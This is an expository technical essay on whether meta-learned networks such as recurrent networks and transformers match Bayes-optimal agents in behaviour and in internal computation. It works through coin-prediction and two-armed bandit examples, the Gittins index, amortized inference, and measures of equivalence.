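# Behavioral and Computational Equivalence between Meta-Learned Agents and Bayes-Optimal Agents

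## Meta-learned agents, Bayes-optimal agents and the question of equivalence

Meta-learning trains a system, usually a neural network, on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new task of the same kind. Bayesian statistics offers an older account of adaptation, in which an agent starts from a probability distribution over the possible tasks, updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and chooses the prediction or action with the best expected result under the updated distribution. If the starting distribution is right, the agent is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no agent with the same information scores better on average. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have argued that meta-learning produces networks that behave very much like Bayes-optimal agents. Some also make the stronger claim that the networks' internal computations resemble those of Bayes-optimal agents.

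### Training over a distribution of tasks

An agent trained to find rewards in one maze learns that maze, while one trained on a broad class of mazes has to learn how to explore. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this contrast to introduce meta-learning and then sets it out as an algorithm.

At the start of each training episode, the training program draws a hidden task parameter θ from a fixed distribution. For a family of coins, θ is the probability of landing heads. The program resets the network's memory, generates a sequence of observations from the task, and has the network predict each observation before showing it. The log loss for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual observation, so confident mistakes produce large losses. After a batch of episodes, the program adjusts the weights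 to lower the total loss, then starts again with new tasks. Because the network never receives θ, it can reach a low loss only by extracting from the early part of an episode whatever helps to predict the rest.

After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. At each step, a recurrent network computes a prediction and a new memory state from the latest observation and its current memory state, which is a list of numbers. Anything the network has learned about the current coin must be stored in that memory state. Ortega and colleagues call this memory-based meta-learning, to distinguish it from methods that learn good initial weights and then continue training on each new task.

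A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no recurrent memory state. It receives the sequence so far as input for each prediction, so the earlier observations serve as its memory. When a transformer improves at a task from the examples in its input, with no change to its weights, researchers call this in-context learning. It is the same arrangement with another architecture. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) makes the identity explicit by defining a "Bayes-filtered transformer" as one trained on sequences generated by drawing a hidden task and then drawing observations from that task. Its examples include the networks behind TabPFN, a system that makes predictions about small data tables from the labelled rows in its input. A language model trained on web text fits the definition less neatly, because nobody can write down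 the distribution of tasks in web text or compute the ideal Bayesian predictor for it. Exact comparisons therefore use small artificial tasks.

### The coin predictor

Suppose that a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and that before any flips every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This starting distribution is called the prior, and here it is Beta(1,1). The Beta(a,b) distribution has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1−θ)^(b−1), which is constant when a = b = 1.

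If the bias is θ, a particular sequence with n_H heads and n_T tails has probability θ^(n_H) · (1−θ)^(n_T). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution over θ given the observations so far, which here is Beta(n_H+1, n_T+1). Each head adds one to the first parameter and each tail adds one to the second.

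The Bayesian agent predicts the next toss by averaging the probability of heads over all possible values of θ, weighting each value by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution. For the coin, this average is the mean of the Beta posterior, so the probability of heads is (n_H+1)/(n_H+n_T+2).

| Tosses so far | Counts (n_H, n_T) | Posterior | Probability of heads next |
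|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | Beta(1,1) | 1/2 |
| H | (1, 0) | Beta(2,1) | 2/3 |
| H T | (1, 1) | Beta(2,2) | 1/2 |
| H T H | (2, 1) | Beta(3,2) | 3/5 |
| H T H H | (3, 1) | Beta(4,2) | 2/3 |

The prediction starts at one half and moves toward the observed frequency as evidence accumulates. In a case that Aswadi and colleagues use, 5 heads in 32 tosses give a posterior of Beta(6,28) and a prediction of 6/34, about 0.18, which is slightly above the raw frequency of 0.16.

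These predictions are Bayes-optimal relative to a particular prior. They have the lowest expected log loss when the coins' biases are drawn from the uniform distribution, though someone who knew a given coin's bias would predict better. The optimal predictions change with the distribution of coins. If the training coins come from Beta(1,5), which favors tails, the optimal probability of heads before any toss is 1/6.

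The order of the tosses doesn't affect the posterior or the predictions that follow from it. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, for example, lead to the same posterior. The counts of heads and tails are therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that loses nothing the task requires. The full record of tosses is also sufficient, but it keeps more than the task requires. An episode of 20 tosses calls for a prediction after any of 1,048,575 possible histories, which the counts reduce to 210 cases. The counts are also minimal, meaning that they keep nothing unnecessary. An agent can't keep only its current prediction, because it also needs to know how much it has seen. As the table shows, the prediction is 2/3 both after one head and after three heads and a tail. If tails comes next, the prediction falls to 1/2 in the first case but only to 4/7 in the second, where the posterior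 rests on more evidence.

Compact summaries of this kind exist for several other simple tasks. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) chose their ten prediction tasks because they have such summaries. For bell-curve observations with an unknown mean and a known spread, the summary is an estimate of the mean and a number for its precision. Each observation moves the estimate toward its own value, by a smaller amount when the estimate is already more precise.

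One can write the coin predictor as a state machine, which has a current state, a transition function that updates the state on each input, and an output function. Its states are the pairs (n_H, n_T), and it starts at (0, 0) with the prediction 1/2. The transition function takes (n_H, n_T) to (n_H+1, n_T) on heads and to (n_H, n_T+1) on tails. The output function then gives (n_H+1)/(n_H+n_T+2), computed from the new counts. The machine's diagram is a triangular lattice in which different paths can lead to the same node. For example, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both lead from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A state machine whose state is the sufficient statistic of the posterior, as it is here, is called a Bayesian state machine.

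A recurrent network with fixed weights is also a state machine. Its memory is the state, and its weights determine how the state changes and what the network outputs. It can therefore be compared directly with the Bayes-optimal agent, and Ortega and colleagues made a first comparison. They trained a recurrent network of 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and projected its memory states onto their two main directions of variation. The points formed a lattice that closely resembled the lattice of counts, though this was a single example judged by eye. They also point out that the training objective does not force the network to merge equivalent histories, and that training from different random starting weights can produce different machines.

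### The two-armed bandit

Unlike a predictor, an agent influences what it observes next, which makes Bayes-optimal behavior much harder to work out. The standard small example is the two-armed bandit, in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and otherwise gives 0. On each turn the agent pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Mikulik and colleagues used episodes of 20 pulls, with each pull counting 0.95 times as much toward the score as the one before it. Training works as before, except that the network's outputs are choices between the arms and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the total reward.

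If both arms have a uniform prior, the posterior consists of two coin posteriors, and four counts suffice: successes and failures on each arm. Updating is as easy as with the coin, but choosing an arm is difficult. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, describe the difficulty as a conflict between learning and earning. Doctors running a trial want to find out which treatment is best and also to treat the patients in the trial as well as they can. Giving every patient the treatment with the best record so far serves the second aim, but it leaves the other treatment untested.

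Suppose arm A has paid off on 5 of 7 pulls and arm B is untried. Under uniform priors, the expected payoff is 6/9 (about 0.67) for A and 0.5 for B. With one pull left, the agent should take A. With many pulls left, trying B has value beyond its expected payoff. If B turns out to be poor, the agent loses a little on a few pulls and goes back to A, but if B turns out to be better, the agent gains on every later pull.

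For a certain class of problems, this value can be computed exactly. John Gittins showed that each arm can be given a number, now called its Gittins index, that depends only on that arm's own record, and that always pulling the arm with the higher index is optimal. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For the bandit, the index is the fixed payment per pull at which an agent would be indifferent between taking the payment and playing the arm, with the right to give the arm up whenever its results disappoint. That right makes an untried arm worth more than its average. Villar and colleagues tabulate the index for a discount of 0.99, where an untried arm has a value of 0.8699, far above its expected payoff of 0.5. Arm A, with 5 successes and 2 failures, has an index of 0.8184, so the optimal policy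 switches to the untried arm, B. If A had failed only once, its index would be 0.8857 and the agent should stay with it.

The index reduces computation because it avoids working backward through every combination of counts on all arms at once. By Villar and colleagues' formulas, a problem with three arms and a horizon of 100 pulls requires about 1.1 billion evaluations without the index and 4,851 with it.

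Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, stresses that the index policy is Bayes-optimal in general only when play goes on forever and each later reward is discounted by a constant factor. Mikulik and colleagues used the policy as their Bayes-optimal agent in episodes of 20 pulls. With a discount of 0.95, roughly 36 percent of the total weight of an endless game falls after the twentieth pull, so an agent that plans for the endless game has more reason to explore than one that knows the episode will stop. The index policy therefore only approximates the optimum in this task. The approximation is probably good, since Lattimore found that a version adjusted for a finite horizon works well with two arms, though he studied rewards with Gaussian noise.

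### Two claims about trained networks

One claim about meta-learned networks is that they behave like Bayes-optimal agents. Given the same tosses, the network and the coin predictor give nearly the same probabilities, and on bandits the networks earn nearly the same reward as Bayes-optimal agents. Ortega and colleagues say that such networks act "as if" they had a probabilistic model. A second claim is that the networks also compute like Bayes-optimal agents, with memory states that correspond to the counts and change as the counts change. Ortega and colleagues call this Bayesian updating "under the hood". Mikulik and colleagues tested it using the notion of simulation from theoretical computer science, in which the steps of one machine map consistently onto steps of another.

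The literature does not always distinguish behavioral from computational equivalence. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which the gap between a transformer's predictions and those of the ideal Bayesian predictor nearly disappears after three or four examples. The paper takes this result, along with a similar match in estimates of the task's parameters, as support for the view that the transformer performs Bayesian inference. Both findings concern the network's outputs and leave open how it computes them.

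For the coin, a simple program can satisfy the first claim and fail the second. The program stores the whole sequence of tosses and looks up its next prediction in a table with one entry for each of the 1,048,575 possible histories. If the entries are right, its predictions over 20 tosses are identical to those of the counting machine. But it treats heads-tails and tails-heads as unrelated cases, and no part of it represents a distribution over the coin's bias. At the twenty-first toss, the counting rule still gives a prediction, while the table has no entry. A trained network could lie anywhere between these extremes. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues were trained on 20 steps but still tracked the Bayesian agent closely in the illustrated runs of 30, which a table of the training histories could not have done. This result alone does not establish what their memory states encode.

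The claim of computational equivalence matters to anyone who wants to say that a network believes something. When Mikulik and colleagues write of the Bayes-optimal agent's "posterior belief", the phrase is harmless because it names a definite object, such as Beta(3,2), that the agent by construction stores, updates on evidence and uses to make its predictions. Applying the word "belief" to a trained network suggests that something in the network does the same job. Matching predictions make that suggestion plausible, but the lookup table matches them too. Some philosophers would reply that believing is just being disposed to behave in the right ways, in which case behavioral equivalence might be enough. On that view, though, the lookup table also has beliefs about the coin until its entries run out.

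## Why training favors Bayesian predictions, and how far the argument reaches

The main reason to expect Bayesian behavior from a meta-trained network is a short mathematical argument by Ortega and colleagues. It works out which predictor would minimize the training loss, regardless of how that predictor is implemented.

### From log loss to the posterior predictive distribution

Write τ for a whole sequence of observations. The training program draws a task θ with probability P(θ), and the task then produces the sequence τ with probability P(τ|θ). A predictor π gives each sequence a probability π(τ), which is the product of the probabilities it gave to the observations one after another. Its log losses over the episode therefore add up to −log π(τ), and its expected loss is

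Σ_θ P(θ) · Σ_τ P(τ|θ) · [−log π(τ)]

The predictor never receives θ, so π(τ) is the same whichever task produced τ, and we can sum over the tasks first. The sum Σ_θ P(θ) · P(τ|θ) is P(τ), the probability of the sequence for someone who knows how often each task comes up but not which one is running. This distribution is called the mixture over tasks. The expected loss becomes −Σ_τ P(τ) · log π(τ), the cross-entropy between the mixture and the predictor.

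A predictor π has the smallest possible cross-entropy loss when it matches the mixture P. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) shows this by subtracting the mixture's own loss from the predictor's. This excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_τ P(τ) · log(P(τ)/π(τ)), which is never negative and equals zero only when π and P agree.

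The mixture's predictions adapt to the data. Suppose that half of the training coins land heads with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. The mixture assigns probability 0.5 to heads on the first toss and ½ · 0.04 + ½ · 0.64 = 0.34 to two heads in a row. After one head, it therefore predicts another with probability 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same number. One head raises the probability of the heads-heavy coin from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability of another head is 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68. A predictor that stayed at 0.5 would have an expected loss of 2 bits over two tosses, compared with about 1.90 bits for the mixture.

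In general, if h is the history so far and x is the next observation, conditioning the mixture on h gives

P(x|h) = Σ_θ P(θ|h) · P(x|θ,h)

Each task supplies its own prediction and the posterior supplies the weights, so this is the posterior predictive distribution.

The result is specific to the log loss. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* uses squared error, for which the same reasoning gives the posterior mean. The posterior mean is still Bayesian, but it is a single number that doesn't indicate how uncertain the prediction is.

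### How hiding the task does the averaging

A training program can't sum over every task and sequence, so it samples them. Among the episodes with the two kinds of coin that open with heads, four fifths come from the heads-heavy coin, because that coin produces an opening head four times as often. The next toss in these episodes is heads 68 percent of the time. The network has had the same input in all of them and started from the same memory state, so it has to make the same prediction for each, and the loss is lowest at 0.68. If the program revealed which coin was in use, the network could predict that coin's probability of heads, 0.8 or 0.2, instead of an average.

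No step in this process computes a posterior. The sampling procedure produces data with the right proportions, and the network fits them. Ortega and colleagues describe this as turning probabilistic inference into curve fitting. They call the result amortized inference, meaning that training has computed the Bayesian update in advance. Several other recent treatments use the term in the same way. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the work of computing posteriors as spread over the training phase, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the trained network does not explicitly run Bayes' rule over a written-down prior.

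*Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) explains that "amortized inference" traditionally meant training a network to output an approximate posterior over the hidden variables behind each observation. A network that meta-learns to predict coin tosses outputs only the probability of the next toss. It isn't trained to output a distribution over the coin's bias, so "inference" here describes the network's mapping from inputs to outputs, not the steps in between.

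Amortizing can also take far more computation than the calculation it replaces. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues called the number of training runs "eye-watering" and pointed to the 100 million trials used for a two-armed bandit. The exact Bayesian agent for that bandit tracks four counts and looks up a precomputed index.

### What the memory has to contain

Ortega and colleagues claim that the network's memory states are sufficient statistics of the past. Mikulik and colleagues call this the stronger, structural claim. Only part of it follows from optimal prediction.

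The memory state of an optimal recurrent network is a sufficient statistic, meaning it retains everything about the past that the network's predictions need. A recurrent network's later outputs depend on the past only through this state. If two histories lead to the same state, the network makes the same predictions after both whenever the later observations are the same. An optimal network must therefore reach different states after two histories that call for different predictions later, as one head and three heads with a tail do for the coin.

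Genewein and colleagues prove a related result, that a network with no memory can't closely match the optimal predictions, however large it is. It can use a different probability at each step, but that probability can't depend on earlier tosses. The optimal predictions settle near 0.2 for a coin of bias 0.2 and near 0.8 for a coin of bias 0.8, and one number per step can't be close to both. The proof extends to predictors that look back a fixed number of steps, although a longer window should bring the predictions closer to optimal in practice.

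The argument does not imply that a trained network's states are minimal. A network that stores heads-tails and tails-heads as separate states but makes the same predictions from both has the same loss as one that merges them. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge this and add that trained networks are often not minimal in practice. They do give a reason to expect some merging. Merging states leaves fewer cases to learn, and without it the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the episode. A network with limited capacity and training data might therefore merge histories because it can't fit them separately. How much merging these limits cause would depend on the network and the task.

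The memory also needn't have the form of a posterior. For the coin, a network could store the two counts, the number of tosses and the current prediction, or the complete list of tosses. An observer could work out the Beta posterior from any of these. But with the complete list, the observer would be doing all of the inference, so we can conclude very little from sufficiency alone about how much of the inference the network has done.

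This is why the wording in this literature is hard to interpret. Ortega and colleagues use both "as if" and "under the hood", and they explain the second phrase as updating without explicitly computing the Bayesian updates. Genewein and colleagues combine the phrases, writing that the network behaves as if it were performing Bayesian inference under the hood. The derivation supports "as if". If "under the hood" means only that the memory is sufficient, it is also true of the lookup table for the coin. The derivation doesn't establish the stronger reading, that the network updates something like a posterior.

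### Whether a real network reaches the optimum

The derivation finds the minimum over all possible predictors. Training searches only the predictors that one network can compute, starting from random weights and making small adjustments. Genewein and colleagues distinguish realizability, which means that some setting of the weights computes the Bayes-optimal predictor, from convergence, which means that training reaches such a setting. Ortega and colleagues assume that training finds the minimizer and call this "a very strong assumption".

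Genewein and colleagues tested the conditions on a harder version of the coin task. The coin's bias changes at unannounced moments within a sequence of 256 tosses, so an optimal predictor has to average over the possible change points as well as the possible biases. They chose rules for placing the changes that allow an exact Bayesian solution. Under one rule, a fair coin flip decides whether the sequence splits at its midpoint, another flip decides the same for each half, and so on. Under another, a change becomes less likely the longer the current stretch has lasted. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with gated memory cells), versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers. They trained each from ten random starts and evaluated them on 10,000 new sequences.

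On the rule where changes become less likely over time, every architecture matched the exact Bayesian predictor almost perfectly from every random start. On the midpoint rule, results varied more between random starts. The best run of each architecture was close to optimal, except for the plain recurrent network, which did slightly worse. The conditions can therefore hold to a good approximation on a fairly demanding task, but success depends on the task distribution, the architecture and sometimes the random start.

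Larger networks also did better in their comparisons, and the largest did best in every family. We would expect this if the smaller networks couldn't represent the optimum. But larger networks may also be easier to train, so we can't tell from a remaining gap in loss which condition has failed. The study covers only binary observations and four kinds of change, and Genewein and colleagues call its extension to more complex data speculative.

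Theory gives some idea of how the gap should shrink. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the optimality result for the limit of infinite model capacity and infinite pretraining data. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* gives a bound for finite cases, using a simplified transformer that weights all the examples in its input equally. If m is the number of features the transformer learns, N the number of training prompts and p the number of examples in each, its expected squared distance from the Bayesian predictor is at most of the order of

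m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

up to logarithmic factors, where α measures how smooth the Bayesian predictor is and d is the dimension of one example. More features make the first term smaller and the second larger, so a bigger network needs more data to benefit from its size. In experiments with a standard transformer, a formula of this shape accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the measured gap. Formulas that used only N or only p accounted for 3 percent or less. The bound applies to the weights that minimize the loss on the training prompts, however, so it takes convergence for granted.

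### Sequences that training rarely produces

Even a network that meets both conditions almost perfectly may be far from Bayesian on some inputs, because the KL divergence weights each sequence by its probability in training. Suppose the training coins have biases spread uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6. A run of 20 heads then comes up about once in 190,000 episodes, so predicting badly during such a run barely raises the network's average loss. Ortega and colleagues therefore claim a match only for the most probable sequences. They add that accuracy elsewhere depends on how the network generalizes, especially on sequences longer than those in training.

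Genewein and colleagues found that the match can persist outside training or weaken gradually. On sequences that changed at random intervals, the networks trained on the rule with the falling chance of change still performed much like the exact algorithm for that rule. The networks trained on the midpoint rule did slightly better than the exact algorithm for theirs, and those that had fitted it most closely seemed to do worst on the new sequences. This makes sense, since a network that closely imitates a Bayesian predictor also imitates its prior, which was now wrong. They also ran networks trained on 256 steps for up to 4,096 steps. All of them did worse relative to the exact algorithm as the sequences got longer, with the LSTMs declining least. However, the midpoint rule places changes differently in longer sequences, so length was not the only difference from training.

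More unusual inputs can put a network into states that no ordinary sequence produces. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained networks on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then searched for a six-step prefix that would prepare them for a coin with a bias of 0.2. No sequence of six real tosses made the predictions optimal, since six tosses leave a Bayesian predictor quite uncertain, but a prefix of six freely adjustable vectors did. The Bayesian argument doesn't cover these vectors because they are not tosses. The theory does help explain why the method could not make the networks optimal for an even mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, since a posterior that starts from a uniform prior can't develop two separate peaks either.

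All of these difficulties apply to language models. The same paper lists limited expressivity, limited data, imperfect optimization and unusual inputs as reasons why a language model might not operate in the Bayesian regime. It also argues that models will come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve. On the training distribution this is true almost by definition, because a lower expected log loss means a smaller KL divergence from the mixture. A lower loss is much weaker evidence that a model will be close to the ideal on a prompt unlike anything in the training text.

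### Agents that choose actions

The derivation needs a target for every prediction, which in sequence prediction is the next observation. A bandit agent has no such target, because its training data include the reward from the chosen arm but not which arm an optimal agent would have chosen. Its observations also depend on its own choices, which change as it learns. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train an agent under these conditions, and the two methods produce different agents.

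One way is to use an expert for each task who knows θ and therefore always pulls the better arm. The network learns to predict the expert's action without seeing θ. The earlier derivation then applies with actions in place of observations, and the optimal network pulls each arm with the posterior probability that it is the better one. This rule is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. During training, the network's own choices must determine which arms get pulled, since the expert's choices would reveal which arm is better. The network chooses without knowing θ, so its choices carry no information about θ, and the posterior treats only the rewards as evidence.

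Thompson sampling is optimal for predicting the expert's action but generally not Bayes-optimal for collecting reward. In the earlier case, arm A has given a reward on 5 of 7 pulls and arm B is untried. Under uniform priors, the probability that B is the better arm is 1/3, so Thompson sampling pulls B with probability 1/3, however many pulls remain. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls A when one pull is left, and always pulls B in an endless game with a discount factor of 0.99.

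A Bayes-optimal agent has to be trained from rewards. Ortega and colleagues describe a version in which the network estimates the total future reward of each action. Its target at each step is the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the next step. The agent starts by choosing almost at random and gradually shifts toward the actions with the highest estimates, at a pace that designers usually find by trial and error. Mikulik and colleagues instead used a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions according to the rewards that follow.

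In both methods, hiding θ still makes the network average over tasks, but the network must now also search for better actions. Convergence is a much stronger assumption for agents than for predictors, because a network that stops exploring too early may never see the data that would correct it. Realizability can also be harder to achieve. The reviewer who objected to the number of training runs also noted that the optimal values in a two-armed bandit are smooth and simple. In chess or Go, by contrast, the relevant facts are all on the board, but finding a good move is so hard that programs search ahead, which the networks of Mikulik and colleagues were not built to do.

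### If the optimum is reachable, what is left to discover?

The same reviewer found the basic result unsurprising, writing that if a network can represent the optimal policy and training rewards exactly that policy, "then it works". Another reviewer asked why anyone would expect something other than Bayes-optimality on such simple problems. Mikulik and colleagues nearly concede the point when they write that meta-training produces a Bayes-optimal policy if the search space contains one and training converges to it.

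This is a fair comment on the derivation, but whether a particular network and training method meet the conditions is an empirical question. The plain recurrent network's shortfall on the midpoint rule shows that they can fail to meet them. How a network behaves on rare and unfamiliar sequences is also an open question, since the loss hardly constrains it.

The remark is weakest against the structural claim. Many different machines produce optimal outputs, and knowing that a network has reached the optimum does not tell us which of them it has become. The reviewer who asked about alternatives to Bayes-optimality suspected that the difference could matter in practice. If a network's states contain distinctions that the Bayesian agent's states lack, the network may have learned accidental patterns in its training data, which might affect its predictions only when the tasks change.

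## Behavioral equivalence: the same outputs on which inputs?

Two agents are behaviorally equivalent over a set of histories if they give the same output distribution after every history in the set. For a predictor, the output is a probability for each possible next observation. For an agent that acts, it is a probability for each action, and the history includes the agent's own earlier actions and their rewards. The claim that a network "behaves like a Bayes-optimal agent" is therefore vague without a stated set of histories. It also needs a measure of error, because trained networks never match a Bayes-optimal agent exactly.

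### Five grades of agreement

Tests of whether a network matches a Bayesian agent range from comparing a single average score to comparing outputs on inputs unlike anything in training. The table lists five grades of equivalence and, for each, a way two coin predictors can meet it and still differ.

| What matches | How the predictors can still differ |
|---|---|
| Average score | On a fair coin, always giving heads 0.4 has the same expected log loss as always giving heads 0.6 |
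| Outputs on typical training histories | One predictor goes wrong after a particular ordering of ten heads and ten tails |
| Outputs on every history up to the training length | One predictor is a lookup table with no entries for longer histories |
| Outputs on typical longer histories | One predictor goes wrong after long runs of heads, which the training coins almost never produce |
| Outputs when the task distribution changes | The predictors respond differently to inputs that no coin produces |

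When the task distribution changes, the Bayesian agent used for comparison keeps its old prior. Suppose a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases is now tested on coins that all land heads 90 percent of the time. An agent built for the new coins would predict heads with probability 0.9 from the start. To be behaviorally equivalent, the network must still predict (n_H+1)/(n_H+n_T+2) after n_H heads and n_T tails, even though this is a poor prediction on the early tosses. A network that adapted faster than this rule would score better but be less equivalent.

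The grades are not strictly ordered. Any set of coins produces strings of heads and tails, so a network that matched the counting rule on every string of every length would match it for any coins. But experimenters can test only a sample of strings, and changing the coins makes them sample strings that were rare in training.

If a network had exactly the Bayesian predictor's average loss, the lower grades of equivalence would be the same. Only the Bayesian predictor reaches the lowest expected log loss, and every finite string of tosses has positive probability under the uniform prior, so the network would have to make the same predictions on every string up to the training length. The grades differ in practice because real networks have a slightly higher loss.

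This argument also requires test tasks drawn from the training prior. Feder and Urbanke (2026) show in *Learning Source Structure* that the difference in average loss equals the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions only under this condition. If the experimenter tests on one fixed coin, the difference can be negative. On a fair coin, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 beats the Bayesian predictor, which starts at 0.5 but reacts to chance runs. Equal loss on a fixed coin is therefore weak evidence of equal predictions.

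### What the usual measures miss

The usual measure for prediction is the summed KL divergence. At each history h, one computes the divergence between the Bayesian prediction P(·|h) and the network's prediction π(·|h), weights it by the probability of h, and adds up the results over all histories and time steps:

Σ_t Σ_h P(h) · KL(P(·|h) ‖ π(·|h)), where h runs over the histories of length t

This sum equals the excess log loss over the whole episode. If the total is ε, the divergence after a history h can be as large as ε/P(h). For example, if the total is 0.01 bits, the divergence after a single head, which has probability 1/2, is at most 0.02 bits. That guarantees a close match, but the same total guarantees almost nothing after a rare history.

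Nearly all long histories are rare. Under the uniform prior, a particular ordered sequence with n_H heads and n_T tails has probability n_H! · n_T!/(n_H+n_T+1)!. For one ordering of ten heads and ten tails, this is 1 in 3,879,876. Balanced sequences are individually the least likely 20-toss sequences, whereas 20 heads in a row has probability 1/21.

Suppose that a network trained on longer episodes follows the counting rule everywhere except after one such balanced ordering, where it gives heads a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5. The divergence there is 2.33 bits, but the network's average loss rises by only about 0.0000006 bits. A test on 10,000 randomly drawn sequences has roughly 1 chance in 390 of including that ordering. If the network made the same mistake after all 184,756 balanced orderings, which together have probability 1/21, its loss would rise by 0.11 bits, and training would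 probably correct it. Average loss therefore depends heavily on how a network responds to the counts overall, and hardly at all on how it responds to any single ordering. To test a particular ordering, an experimenter has to choose it as an input rather than rely on random sampling.

For agents that act, the usual measure is the difference in return, the average total reward of the trained agent minus that of the Bayes-optimal agent. This measure does not detect differences between actions of equal value. With two untried arms and the same prior on both, an agent that always starts with the left arm earns as much on average as one that always starts with the right. Choosing a slightly worse arm also lowers the return very little. And because each agent usually plays its own episodes, the comparison never tests the trained agent on histories that its own choices rule out, such as those that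 begin with the right arm if it always starts with the left.

One can instead feed both agents the same histories and compare their action probabilities. This reveals differences that don't show up in the return, but it also counts a different choice between equally good arms as an error. A near-equal return, like the one Mikulik and colleagues' networks achieved on bandits, shows that the agents perform about equally well, but not how closely their choices agree.

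### Early claims about transformers

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) gave an influential early Bayesian account of in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. As Feder and Urbanke summarize it, they modeled pretraining text as a mixture of hidden concepts and explained in-context learning as inference about which concept had generated the prompt. Their guarantees apply to an idealized model in the limit of long prompts. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, from the same year, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues took the more practical approach of choosing a prior and training networks on data sampled from it. They called the results prior-data fitted networks. Neither paper guarantees that a given network matches the Bayesian predictor.

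Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, compared transformers with Bayesian predictors on regression problems. Sufficiently capable transformers, whether trained on a single family of functions or a mixture, tracked the Bayesian predictor on functions from the training families but departed from it on functions from outside them.

### When training repeats a limited set of tasks

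According to Xie and colleagues, a network solves a new prompt by recognizing a concept from its training. If so, it should do badly on tasks that differ from all its training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by training transformers on a fixed, limited set of tasks.

Each task was a linear regression problem with a hidden list of eight weights, w. Each example had eight random inputs, x, and a target, which was the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The network saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each target before seeing it. Before training, the experimenters drew M weight lists from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them.

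This design makes two priors plausible, each with its own exact Bayesian predictor. With a prior over only the M training lists, the predictor starts with equal weights on the lists and multiplies the weight of list w by exp(−(y − w·x)²/2σ²) for each example, where σ² is the noise variance. It then predicts with the weighted average of the lists. With a prior over all possible lists, the best predictor is ridge regression, which fits the examples while pulling the coefficients toward zero. Only the predictor with the M-list prior minimizes the training loss.

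A coin example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose all the training coins have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, though the process that made them could have produced any bias. After one head, a predictor that knows the two training biases gives the next head a probability of 0.68, and the counting rule gives it 0.67, so the two are hard to tell apart. After 12 heads and 8 tails, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.59.

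With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed like the predictor with the M-list prior, doing very well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression. To see where the behavior changed, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences per task. The extra data made the predictions more like those of the M-list predictor up to a threshold between 2^14 (16,384) and 2^15 (32,768) tasks, and more like those of ridge regression beyond it. At the threshold, each task had already appeared in roughly 4,000 to 8,000 training sequences, but the network still didn't specialize in its training tasks, so its training loss stayed above the minimum.

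Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks had not trained for long enough by training a smaller model for four times as many steps, and its threshold did not move. They also considered whether the network had learned a blurred version of the M-list prior, with each list spread into a small cloud. The transformer beat a predictor using this blurred prior on new tasks, even after they tuned the amount of blur in the predictor's favor.

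Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, extended the comparison to three kinds of task. They used linear regression, a classification task, and a many-sided version of the coin task in which the network draws colored balls from an urn with unknown proportions. They call the predictor with a prior over the training tasks "memorizing" and the one with a prior over the underlying distribution "generalizing". For each trained network h they computed

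d_rel = (r + 1)/2, with r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)

where d is a distance between predictions, G is the generalizing predictor and M the memorizing one. A value of 0 means that the network matches G, and 1 means that it matches M. A network halfway between the two scores 0.5, but so does one that is equally far from both, and for this reason Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances.

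In all three settings, the networks behaved like one of these predictors for most combinations of training time and number of tasks. With a moderate number of tasks, they first resembled the generalizing predictor and later moved toward the memorizing one. The prior under which a network looks Bayesian can therefore change during training even though the data stay the same.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the change as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. They model the network's prediction as a weighted average of M and G, and the log odds of the two weights as

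γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's training loss is than the generalizing predictor's, and ΔK is a penalty for the memorizing predictor's greater complexity. Complexity is estimated from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data, and ΔK is the difference between these sizes after they are raised to a power β. Early in training the penalty dominates and favors the generalizing predictor. Later the evidence from the loss grows to match the penalty.

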